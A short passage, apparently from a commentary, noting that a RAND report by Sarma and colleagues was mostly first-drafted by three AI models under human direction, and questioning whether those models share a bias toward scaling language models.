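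The same concern applies to written analysis. Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 produced most of the first draft of their RAND report, with people directing, checking and revising it. Using models from three companies may offset bias toward any one company, but all three have staked their future on scaling language models, so a shared bias toward scaling could remain.
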